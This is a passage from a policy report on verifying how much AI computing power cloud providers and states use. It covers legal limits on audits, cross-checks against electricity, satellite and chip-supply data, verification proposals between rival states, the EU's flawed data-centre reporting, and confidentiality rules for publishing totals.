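Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private, even on someone else's computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing, which hides data from the provider itself. One lower court has compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container, which the police generally can't open without a warrant. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

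Courts also disagree about how terms of service affect customers' privacy. One judge found that a user had consented to searches of his Microsoft cloud folders by accepting the company's terms, while an appeals court held that an internet provider's right of access did not end its customers' privacy in their email.

The risk that a provider would count as a government agent, bound by the Fourth Amendment, depends on what the law makes it do. Online companies must report child abuse images they find, but the law doesn't make them search, and appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. By the same reasoning, a duty to report training runs that a provider already knows about may carry less of this risk than a duty to look for them.

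If an automatic workload classifier flags a job as suspicious and no employee has looked at it, officials may need a warrant to examine the underlying data. In cases about automatically flagged images and emails, two federal appeals courts have required a warrant and two others have not. An auditor who compares only hours avoids this problem.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a report that a customer used a certain amount of compute on certain dates would pass. The US proposal of January 2024 went further because someone would have had to judge which models could help with cyberattacks, so a court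 might apply a stricter test to it.

She expects courts to apply the strictest test to a law that forced providers to build a way into encrypted data. Some courts have treated software code as speech, and such a law would make a company write code that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the court never ruled on the argument. Critics reply that code that only performs a function is not expression.

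The White House has given little guidance on any of this. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticises the White House's national AI framework for invoking the First Amendment to protect technology companies without addressing the Fourth Amendment's limits on the data the government can order them to hand over.

#### Surprise inspections

The provider has rights too, and they matter most for unannounced visits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance for a neutral party to review the demand first.

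A law on compute audits would therefore need a quick way to obtain a warrant, unless providers agree to inspections as a condition of a licence. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get a warrant without suspecting the company of anything if they show that they chose the site according to a general and neutral plan. A plan that picks data centres at random would probably qualify.

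## Checking reports against power, buildings and chips

An auditor who checks a provider's logs, invoices and inventories can catch many mistakes but can't find a data centre that the provider never mentioned. To find one, a government needs evidence from another source, such as the company that sold the chips, the utility that supplied the electricity or a satellite operator.

The table ranks these sources by how little the provider can influence them, starting with the most independent. The order is a judgement and assumes that the provider is an ordinary company, not a government.

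| Source | Who produces it | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Anyone with a satellite or an aircraft | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Can't show which chips are inside |
| Utility metering | The utility | Electricity a site takes from the grid | Misses power the site generates itself |
| Chip makers' sales | The seller | Number and type of chips sold | The first buyer may not be the user |
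| Customs data | The exporter or importer, with spot checks by officials | Goods that cross a border | Rarely gives a count of chips |
| Grid registries | Utilities, partly from what customers tell them | Location and size of large connections | Planned sites may never open |
| Sensors at the site | Whoever installs and guards them | Activity of individual machines | They stand on the provider's premises |

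The most independent sources also tend to reveal the least about computing. A satellite image is hard to fake but mostly shows the outside of the building, whereas a sensor beside a rack might track a single job, but the provider controls the room and could tamper with it. Utility meters are a good compromise. The utility wants to bill for every kilowatt-hour and the data centre doesn't want to overpay, so both have a reason to keep the reading accurate.

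### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of accelerators from a meter reading, an official first has to subtract the electricity used for cooling and other building systems. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. Google reports a PUE of about 1.1 across its data centres, while surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, have found averages between 1.5 and 1.6 for years. Some of the power that reaches the computing equipment runs storage, network switches and ordinary servers rather than accelerators.

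The official then divides the remaining power by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server's power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per accelerator. The equivalent B200 server can draw about 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per accelerator. Newer racks generally need more power per chip, so officials would have to update these figures with each generation.

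For a site with a steady load of 100 MW, the calculation gives these results. The shares for other equipment are assumptions.

| | Efficient site (PUE 1.1, 5% for other equipment) | Less efficient site (PUE 1.5, 15% for other equipment) |
|---|---|---|
| Power left for accelerators and their servers | 86 MW | 57 MW |
| Accelerators, if all are H100s | 66,000 | 44,000 |
| Accelerators, if all are B200s | 48,000 | 31,000 |

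An official who knows only the load would have to accept any reported count from 31,000 to 66,000 accelerators. If the official also knows the chip model, the highest estimate is about 1.5 times the lowest, and knowing the site's PUE removes most of that gap.

The estimate is most useful as a limit. Suppose a provider declares 20,000 H100s at a site. The chips would need only about 46 MW even in the less efficient building, so a steady reading of 80 MW means something else is running there. Conversely, a site that never draws more than 20 MW can't be running 50,000 B200s at full power. This second limit isn't exact because operators can run chips more slowly to save electricity, so a careful official would leave a margin.

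A low power reading is weaker evidence. It puts an upper limit on how much hardware is running, but it can't prove that the site has no other chips, because chips that are switched off or in boxes use no power.

#### Why power is a poor measure of work

The same electricity can support very different amounts of useful computing. A less efficient 100 MW site, with H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, performs about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month. A more efficient one, with B200s at 40 per cent, performs about 1.1 × 10²⁶, or five times as much. Using 8-bit numbers on the B200s could raise that to ten times. Both sites would have the same electricity bill, because chips still draw much of their full power while waiting for data from memory.

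Estimates of how much AI services do with a given amount of electricity vary just as widely. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that studies' estimates of the energy used by one language-model query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Using those figures to convert a year's electricity into a number of queries could give results that differ by a factor of more than twelve.

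This method cannot detect small groups of chips. The roughly 750 H100s that reach the American remote-access limit need about 1 MW, including their servers. Cooling and other overheads at the 100 MW site take much more, between 9 and 33 MW, and the power used for cooling varies with the weather.

### What American utilities have to report

Several new US measures would give officials electricity figures from utilities instead of data-centre companies. In early December 2026, only one was producing such figures.

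| Measure | Who reports | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's Large Load Registry | Utilities in PJM's region | 50 MW at one site | Running since 12 October |
| Changes to Form EIA-861 | Utilities nationwide | None in the September draft's definition | Law signed on 3 December; form still to be revised |
| Form EIA-872 | Data-centre operators | 1 MW | Proposed; comments due by 26 January 2027 |

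#### The 50 MW registry

The registry belongs to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including the area of northern Virginia where many data centres are clustered. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, approved the registry but does not run it. PJM's original plan, proposed in July, went much further and would have let PJM curtail large users' power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

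On 9 October the commission rejected most of that plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found the curtailment rules intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. The commission kept the registry. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, utilities must now report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, gives the threshold as 50 MW.

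In a filing of 16 November, PJM proposed using the registry to set a baseline for each large customer's existing service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM would then study any request for service above that baseline. It asked the commission to decide within 120 days, so the baselines could be in force by spring 2027. They would help someone checking compute reports, because a provider that doubled its declared chips at a site would normally need a bigger connection too.

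By the earlier calculation, a site just under 50 MW could have 16,000 to 33,000 accelerators. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in five days to two weeks. Many cloud sites may be smaller. The Vanguard USA cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 large US data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average load of 23 MW each. Peak loads are higher, but a registry with a 50 MW threshold could still miss a large share of these sites.

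A list based on power requests could also include sites that don't exist yet. PJM's forecast attributes 30 of the 32 gigawatts of peak growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centres, and its filing lists "speculative requests" as a problem with its current process. An official should therefore use the metered load of a connected site as evidence, not the load a developer has requested.

Other regions may have different rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that six regional grid operators, including PJM, have proposed their own requirements for large loads. The proposals use size thresholds but would not create a single national system. Grid operators collect these data to plan their networks, so a government office would probably need separate legal authority to see the data and compare them with compute reports.

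#### Form EIA-861

American utilities report their sales, revenue and customer numbers to the Energy Information Administration every year on Form EIA-861. The form divides these figures into broad groups such as residential and commercial, so data centres are counted within much larger totals.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act requires the agency to add computing sites to the form, according to 商傳媒. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

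Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law-firm note on the version released on 30 September, places the reporting duty in Section 2114. That version covered a "data center entity", meaning one or more electricity customers at one location whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. It excluded computers that only support another business, such as a factory's server room.

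The final wording may differ from the September version, which gave the federal regulator 270 days to revise its policy on transmission prices. Coin Insider gives 90 days for the law as signed, and EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) also mentions a 90-day deadline.

Officials could use the revised form to test individual compute reports if it gives a figure for each site. A single total for all the data centres that a utility serves would help only where one company dominates the area.

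Form EIA-872, the agency's proposed survey of data centres, is less independent because operators would fill it in. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) describes the survey as a response to the limits of modelled estimates. The survey would be useful for verification if operators' answers were compared with the utilities' figures. The proposal includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, which should make it easier to match an operator's answer to the right meters.

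#### When the meter misses the load

A data centre can also run without the grid, at least for a while, on the batteries and generators it keeps for power cuts. Some sites produce much of their own electricity. If a site switches to its own supply, the utility's meter shows a sudden drop even though the chips keep working.

These switches also worry grid operators, because suddenly losing a very large customer can destabilise the network. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent separate proposals on computing loads to the federal regulator in November. NERC's would cover data centres of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections, according to 商傳媒. PJM's would require large computing sites to stay connected through disturbances, and it cites an incident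 in PJM's region on 22 July 2026. Both proposals concern grid stability, but a site that switched to its own supply less often would also have more reliable meter readings.

To measure the whole load, officials would need meters on the site's own generators, or at least records of the fuel they burn.

### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI bases its figures on chip ownership mainly on sales and spending, but it estimates the capacity of individual data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI's researchers therefore identify the cooling equipment outside or on top of the building, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. This gives an approximate power capacity, which they can convert into a number of accelerators in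 the same way as a meter reading.

Images taken over several months also show when a building gets its roof, cooling units and electrical substation. An official can compare these dates with when the provider says its chips came online. But cooling equipment shows what a site could support, not what it is using. Operators install spare units in case some fail, and may finish the cooling for a hall long before the chips arrive.

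Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis, which generated electricity with on-site gas turbines. The city's mayor had said that 15 turbines were in use, but the images showed heat coming from 33. This showed that the site was producing far more power than officials believed, which the utility's meter would not have shown. The images gave no information about the site's chips.

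Companies seldom disclose enough to test outside estimates properly, but CoreWeave has disclosed enough for a rough check. In November 2025 it told investors that it expected to have more than 850 MW of active power by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running by then, which works out at about 1.1 kW each. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW with its server, and a B200 needs about 0.8 kW for each H100-equivalent of computing speed, so the power figure and the chip estimate are consistent for a company with a mixture of both chips.

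The check is weak, though, because any estimate between about 650,000 and 1.1 million would have passed, even without allowing for cooling. It could expose a company that doubled its figures but not one whose figures were 20 per cent off.

Governments can use private data for some of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that private firms maintain data sets with direct or indirect information about data centres. An official should ask where a firm gets its figures, because a database that repeats the cloud provider's own announcements is not independent evidence.

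Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as useful but less robust supplements to their main methods. Scher and Thiergart also prefer to follow chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several locations, so a state could avoid building anything conspicuous. Chips are easier to follow because their supply chain is short and involves few companies.

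### Following the chips

Sales records are most useful for catching a provider that reports too little. If Nvidia delivered 50,000 accelerators to a company that declares 40,000, the company has to explain where the other 10,000 went. It may have resold them or left them in storage, and it should have documents in either case.

Many chips reach their users through server manufacturers, so an official may have to trace a chip through two or three companies. Chip makers are not entirely impartial either. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave, one of its large customers.

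Sales records also help somewhat with a provider that designs its own chips. Google doesn't manufacture its TPUs; Broadcom supplies many of them, and their production depends on other companies' factories. These companies can't say how Google uses the TPUs, but their deliveries limit how many it can have.

The same approach works further up the supply chain. Leading accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An H100 uses five active stacks and a B200 uses eight. If these companies delivered a million suitable stacks to a country's chip industry, that industry could make at most 200,000 accelerators like the H100 or 125,000 like the B200. Stockpiles from earlier years would raise that limit, so an official would need delivery records covering several years.

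Customs data cover shipments that chip makers don't record, such as resale from one country to another. Importers and exporters declare a category of goods with a value and often a weight, but the category for servers usually includes machines without any accelerators. Estimating the number of accelerators from the declared value also requires assuming a price. For example, $300 million of servers would contain 7,500 accelerators at a hypothetical price of $40,000 per accelerator including its server, but 5,000 at $60,000. If the provider is also the importer, it supplies part of the customs data used to check its report.

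Combining sources helps when their errors are unrelated. If estimates from chip sales, electricity use and cooling equipment all come to about 50,000 accelerators and the provider declares 30,000, a mistake in the assumed power usage effectiveness (PUE) can't explain the gap. Three estimates based on the same company announcement would be no better than one.

### Agreements between states that distrust each other

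In an agreement between rival states, much of this evidence would no longer be independent. A government could order its utilities to alter meter readings or its customs officers to change declarations. Satellite images and foreign chip makers' records would still be independent, but neither shows what the chips are calculating. The inspecting state would therefore want its own sensors inside the data centre, but the other state would fear that they could be used to steal its models.

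Researchers have proposed several ways to verify reported compute use. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, one of which compares the work a state declares with readings from external sensors. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running part of the declared work. In a newer design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI-safety organisation, Cankaya proposes recording the traffic between machines (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*).

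| Proposal | What it would show | Access it needs | Maturity and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| External sensors (Baker and colleagues) | Whether declared jobs account for all the work that known accelerators did | Sensors in the data centre and a separate, secure cluster | Unsolved technical problems; many parts unbuilt or untested |
| Partial re-running (Scher and Thiergart) | Whether a job was what the state declared | The job's code and data, inside a data centre that both sides trust | Needs years of research; no such trusted data centre is ready |
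| Network recording (Cankaya) | Which job ran on which machine, and when | Devices on the network cables, guards, and an isolated room for checks | Working draft; links to a first test of one component, memory wiping |

#### Comparing declared work with sensor readings

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which analysts estimate the accelerators' total compute from external sensors, such as power meters. The state declares its jobs, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. Computers that both sides have physically secured then check whether the declared jobs are real and whether their compute adds up to the estimated total. If the jobs pass both checks, too little compute remains for a forbidden job. An auditor applies the same reasoning to a provider's logs.

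This power check is only as accurate as analysts' conversion of power to compute. If they could estimate the total only to within 10 per cent, they could miss about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter at the 50,000-accelerator provider from the audit example, which is more than the EU's threshold for a single model.

To reduce that error, researchers would have to predict a job's utilisation, which is an open problem, and what its power readings should look like. Baker and colleagues also want tamper-evident server enclosures and better tests for code and data designed to fool the checkers. Inspectors could add external sensors to existing accelerators, so states would not have to replace their chips.

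This RAND working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. It draws on existing research, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis, and covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. It concludes that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until there is substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start much sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. For this reason, the researchers recommend several independent layers.

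#### Re-running part of the work

Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which a data centre records what its chips did. Inspectors can't repeat all of that work, so they would rerun parts of their choosing in a trusted data centre and check whether the results match. A state that declared a false job would have to provide code and data that produced the recorded results.

The trusted data centre needs to be large enough to repeat the share of work that inspectors want to check. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the work of a million accelerators at the same pace would take about 1,000 accelerators of the same type. Repeating 1 per cent would take about 10,000, and a cluster of that size would be valuable enough that both states would have to guard it.

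Results may also differ slightly even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers as they calculate and accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Inspectors therefore have to control the conditions or decide how large a difference to accept, and a falsely reported job might pass if they accept too large a difference.

For sites that a state says it uses only to answer users' questions, Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction instead. Inspectors would limit how much data can pass into and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Each group's connection could carry text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The restriction would require physical access and monitoring but no access to code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

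They are more doubtful that power readings alone can identify jobs when a determined state is trying to hide them. This might become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what each kind of job looks like. They conclude more generally that greater access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if both states agreed to let them in.

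#### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya argues that a total in FLOP would not be enough for the rules that rival states might want, such as allowing only approved models to run. The proposed system therefore records individual jobs, in four steps:

1. Small devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines and calculate a signed hash of it, so that nobody can secretly change the record later.
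2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The data centre's owner keeps the full record.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the owner has to load the matching records into isolated computers, which re-run the work.
4. Those computers release only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Neither state would trust a chip made by the other, so each would repeat the security-critical calculations on its own hardware and compare results. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment. The design is meant to use existing parts and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

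The system doesn't have to catch every violation, because even a moderate chance of detection adds up over time. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation each month, and each month's chance was independent, a state would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of keeping it hidden for a year.

False alarms may be the harder problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If a hardware fault made one honest job in a million fail the check, inspectors would get several false alarms a day. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated each one as a violation, but routinely dismissing them would give a cheating state an excuse. The draft calls for tests to find out which faults are common, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that gives inspectors increasing access until they can tell an error from a violation.

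## Missing reports, errors and confidentiality when few companies report

Most faulty reports will probably come from ordinary mistakes and missed deadlines. When only a few companies report, each of those mistakes has a large effect on the total.

If every large provider reports, sampling error (the chance difference between a sample and the whole population) nearly disappears. Only the estimate for exempt companies can still contain any. But with so few companies reporting, one company's mistake can noticeably change the total. In the invented market of ten providers, the largest has 30 per cent of the compute. If it overstates its use by 20 per cent, the total is 6 per cent too high.

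| What goes wrong | Error in the total with 1,000 equal companies | Error with the ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| The largest company reports 20% too much | 0.02% | 6% |
| The largest company doesn't report | 0.1% | 30% |
| Every company is typically off by 20%, in random directions | About 0.6% | About 8.5% |
| Every company misreads the form and reports 20% too much | 20% | 20% |

Random errors in companies' reports partly cancel out in the total, though much less with ten unequal companies than with a thousand equal ones. Errors don't cancel out when companies misread a question in the same way. For example, if a form asks for a chip's peak rate without ruling out the "sparse" one, every provider that copies that figure from Nvidia's data sheet will report twice the compute it has. An official looking for outliers would miss the error if all ten providers made it. To catch such errors,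 officials can watch a few providers fill in a trial version of the form, or compare the answers with outside evidence such as power readings.

A constant error doesn't affect the growth rate until the company stops making it. If the largest provider overstates its use by 20 per cent in one quarter and reports correctly in the next, true market growth of 26 per cent will look like 19 per cent.

### What happened in the EU

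The EU's data-centre reports concern energy and water rather than compute, but they show what can go wrong when a government starts collecting figures. Operators had until September 2024 to file the first reports, which covered 2023. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, only 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites had reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes.

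| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries supplied no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent ranges instead of exact figures for three sites, so the researchers left them out. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline. German sites eventually made up 44 per cent of all those in the analysis, so one country's late submission could change the results for Europe as a whole.

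The 35 per cent is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many sites had to report. No country could supply a full count of its data centres, and the researchers relied heavily on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. Their estimate of the total also includes sites below the 500 kW threshold. The report puts 21 per cent of the responding sites (about 160) below that threshold, but its breakdown by size lists only 101. Most of the others had apparently left their capacity blank, so the report seems to have counted sites with missing answers as below the threshold.

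#### Blank and implausible answers

Most reporting sites answered the main questions. About 97 per cent gave a usable figure for total energy consumption and 94 per cent for installed IT power, but only 73 per cent gave one for the temperature of their waste heat. In the first round, operators could leave out many of the energy and water figures if they gave a reason.

Many answers were implausible. The researchers checked four ratios, such as energy use relative to capacity, and only 77 per cent of sites passed overall. Sites did worst on "full load hours", the time a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some sites' figures exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year, and others were below 50.

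A few wrong entries can greatly distort the published averages. The average site had 17 MW of installed IT power, but the median was only 1.3 MW. The average IT energy use corresponds to a steady load of about 1.8 MW, which would mean the average site ran at about a tenth of its capacity. A single mistake could explain most of this gap. If one 10 MW site had entered its capacity in watts instead of kilowatts, it would have raised the average by almost 14 MW. The report warns that outliers or confused units may distort some of its averages.

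Another of the report's checks required a site's installed power in kilowatts to be no higher than its yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours. About 20 sites failed, even though a site needed to use only the equivalent of one hour at full power in a year to pass.

But an extreme value can be correct. Some sites had a very high PUE because they had just opened and were running their cooling before most of the servers arrived. If officials had deleted every extreme value, they would have lost these reports too.

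#### Why the answers were so poor

Some operators did not have the information. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Their operators may not know what those servers do, and contracts may forbid them to share what they do know. The researchers also suspect that the indicator of server capacity was too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU servers.

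The form and website also caused trouble. Five of nine operators who answered a survey question called the definitions unclear, and three-quarters of 71 workshop participants found reporting difficult or fairly difficult. These are small groups, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The EU's reporting software had no automatic checks, so it would accept an impossible figure without a warning.

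Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped prepare the study, said no clear picture of energy consumption had emerged, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

#### The second round and the new rules

The second round, covering 2024, had similar problems, at least in the Netherlands. The Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 per cent of the Dutch sites that filed, which accounted for 48 per cent of the reported space, omitted their total energy use, their IT energy use or both. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) adds that confidentiality concerns "compromised" the round across the EU.

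The European Commission published a user manual, a reporting guide and answers to common questions in September 2025. In March 2026 it proposed larger changes. Its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) would set a stricter timetable, rewrite several definitions and drop the questions about data traffic, which some operators had struggled to answer. It would also amend the confidentiality clause so that the EU could publish a label for each site.

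The European Commission published the final version of its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), each label would grade a site's energy and water efficiency. A site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one above 1.9 gets a G. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels.

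The Commission based the grades partly on data from the first round, so errors in that round may have affected the boundaries between grades. It is also planning minimum performance standards. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE opposes these for now in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2025), arguing that the EU first needs reliable data from several rounds. If governments accept that argument, companies that want to postpone a rule have less reason to report well.

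### How to repair a report

When only ten companies report, officials can ask about every suspicious figure. They should start with the figures that affect the total most. In the invented market, a 10 per cent error by the largest provider changes the total by 3 per cent, while a 50 per cent error by the smallest changes it by 1 per cent.

A few calculations in the reporting form would catch many mistakes before the company submits it. The form should reject impossible figures, such as more accelerator-hours than the declared chips could have supplied. It should accept unlikely figures, such as a doubling of capacity in one quarter, if the company explains them. The European Commission's researchers recommend similar checks, with hard limits for impossible answers and warnings for unusual ones.

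Comparing a report with the company's earlier figures reveals sudden changes, but it doesn't detect errors the company repeats in every report. It can also make an honest correction look suspicious. Officials should therefore ask the company about a sudden change before they adjust any figures.

Penalties help mainly with missing and late reports. Some EU countries have such penalties, but a small fixed fine is little deterrent to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips. American suppliers have a stronger reason to file their monthly chip reports, because those reports are a condition of shipping to certain countries without a licence. A government should be more lenient with companies that report their own mistakes, because otherwise companies may hide them.

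#### Estimating a missing figure

Suppose the market used 100 units of compute last quarter. This quarter, one of the ten providers misses the deadline, and compute use at the other nine has grown by 26 per cent. The usual estimate assumes that the missing company's use grew at the same rate. The table shows the result if its use actually stayed level or doubled.

| Missing company's previous share | Estimated total | True total if its use stayed level | True total if its use doubled |
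|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 126 | 125.5 | 127.5 |
| 30% | 126 | 118 | 148 |
| 60% (in a more concentrated market) | 126 | 110 | 170 |

An estimate of a missing company's compute use is good enough if that company is the smallest, but for the dominant company it mostly reflects an assumption about that company. The estimate is no better than a guess if the provider has never filed before, its business differs from everyone else's, and the outside evidence is imprecise. For example, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind's capacity is about two and a half times the lower end. When the estimate is no better than a guess, the agency should either publish the total for the companies that did report and say that it is incomplete, or give a range for the whole market.

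Even when many companies report, officials need to know which ones did not. The Dutch sites that left out their energy use were, on average, about two and a half times as large as the others. Scaling up the reported energy by the number of sites would give a total 1.37 times the reported amount, while scaling by floor space would give 1.92 times. Scaling by floor space is probably better, but it assumes the missing sites use as much energy per square metre as the rest.

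The EU researchers tried to fill the gaps in their data from other sources, with little success. They contacted authorities and industry associations in countries with few or no reports and received one reply, which they couldn't use because it contained only ranges. Published studies helped with a few indicators, such as installed power, but not with most.

Once the missing report arrives, the agency should replace its estimate and publish the revision. But a revision can reveal a company's figure. If the agency first publishes 70 units for nine providers and later publishes 100 because the tenth has filed, anyone can work out that the tenth had 30. It is safer to revise several companies' figures at once, on a fixed date.

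### The p% rule

Statistical agencies usually promise not to reveal individual answers, and use disclosure control to keep that promise. The EU's data-centre scheme uses a simple form of it, withholding figures for any country, type or size class with fewer than three reporting sites. This protects sites but not necessarily companies, because all the sites behind a published figure could belong to the same operator.

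The Commission's study doesn't seem to have applied even this rule consistently. One chart of average PUE by country and size gives 2.56 for Finnish sites between 500 kW and 1 MW. According to the text, only two sites in that group had reported. Either operator could use its own figure to narrow down the other's.

Requiring a minimum number of reporters also doesn't protect confidentiality when one is much larger than the rest. Suppose three providers report 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, and the agency publishes the total of 100. The second provider can subtract its own 30 to learn that the other two reported 70 between them, so the largest reported at most 70, only 17 per cent above its true figure.

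The p% rule prevents this. An agency may publish a total only if the second-largest reporter can't use it to place the largest within p per cent of its true figure. In practice, everything the smaller companies report must add up to at least p per cent of the largest company's figure:

Total − largest − second largest ≥ p% × largest

In the example, the left side is 10. If p is 20, the right side is 12, so the agency cannot publish the total. If p is 15, the right side is 9, so it can. The rule is based on what the second-largest provider could infer because, after the largest, it has the most to subtract from the total. The smallest provider could conclude only that the largest has at most 90.

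The value of p is a policy choice. The rule also assumes that reporters know little about one another. If the second provider knew that the third had at least 5 units, it could work out that the largest had no more than 65, which is only 8 per cent above the true figure. If the second and third compared their figures, they could calculate the largest provider's figure exactly.

The ten-provider market easily passes the rule, because the eight smaller companies together have 48 units and the rule requires 6. More detailed tables are more likely to fail. For example, a separate line for Google's TPUs would mostly describe one company.

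Two or more published figures can also reveal a hidden one. If an agency publishes a national total of 100 and gives 35 and 25 for two of the country's three regions, anyone can subtract to find the third region's 40. To keep that figure hidden, the agency would have to hide a second region's figure as well.

### Ways to publish less

An agency that can't publish the total of 100 has several other options:

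| Method | What the agency does in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Withholds the total | The public learns nothing about the market's size |
| Coarser groups | Adds a neighbouring country where other companies have 40 units, and publishes 140 | No national figure |
| Delay | Publishes the total two years later | The figure is too old for many decisions |
| Ranges | Publishes "75 to 125" | Hides a lot of growth |
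| Consent | Asks the largest company to allow publication | The company can refuse |
| Restricted access | Shows the three figures to approved researchers | The public has to trust them |

Coarser groups work less well for compute than for most industries, because the same few companies operate in many countries. If the neighbouring country has the same three providers with the same shares, the combined figures are 120, 60 and 20. The smallest company's figure is still only 17 per cent of the largest's, so the total fails the rule. Lowering the size threshold for reporting may help more. A fourth reporter with 2 units would raise the smaller companies' sum in one country from 10 to 12, which is enough to pass.

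Delaying publication makes the result of the subtraction less useful, though it doesn't prevent it. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, a two-year-old figure is 16 per cent of the current one. Publishing the total as a range protects the current figure. If the range were "75 to 125", the second provider could conclude only that the largest has at most 95. The agency should fix the bands in advance, because a range centred on the true total would reveal it.

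If the largest company agrees, the agency can publish the total without exposing the others too closely. The largest company could deduce only that the second has no more than 40 units, which is 33 per cent above the true figure. But the agency should not also publish the largest company's figure of 60, because everyone would then know that the other two have 40 between them, and each of those two could calculate the other's exact figure.

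Restricting access to the data preserves the most detail. The researchers who studied the EU's first round of reporting signed a confidentiality declaration and received selected indicators with names removed and locations given only by country. Removing names would do little to keep compute reports confidential, since anyone in the industry could identify a provider with several million accelerators.

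### Who should see the figures

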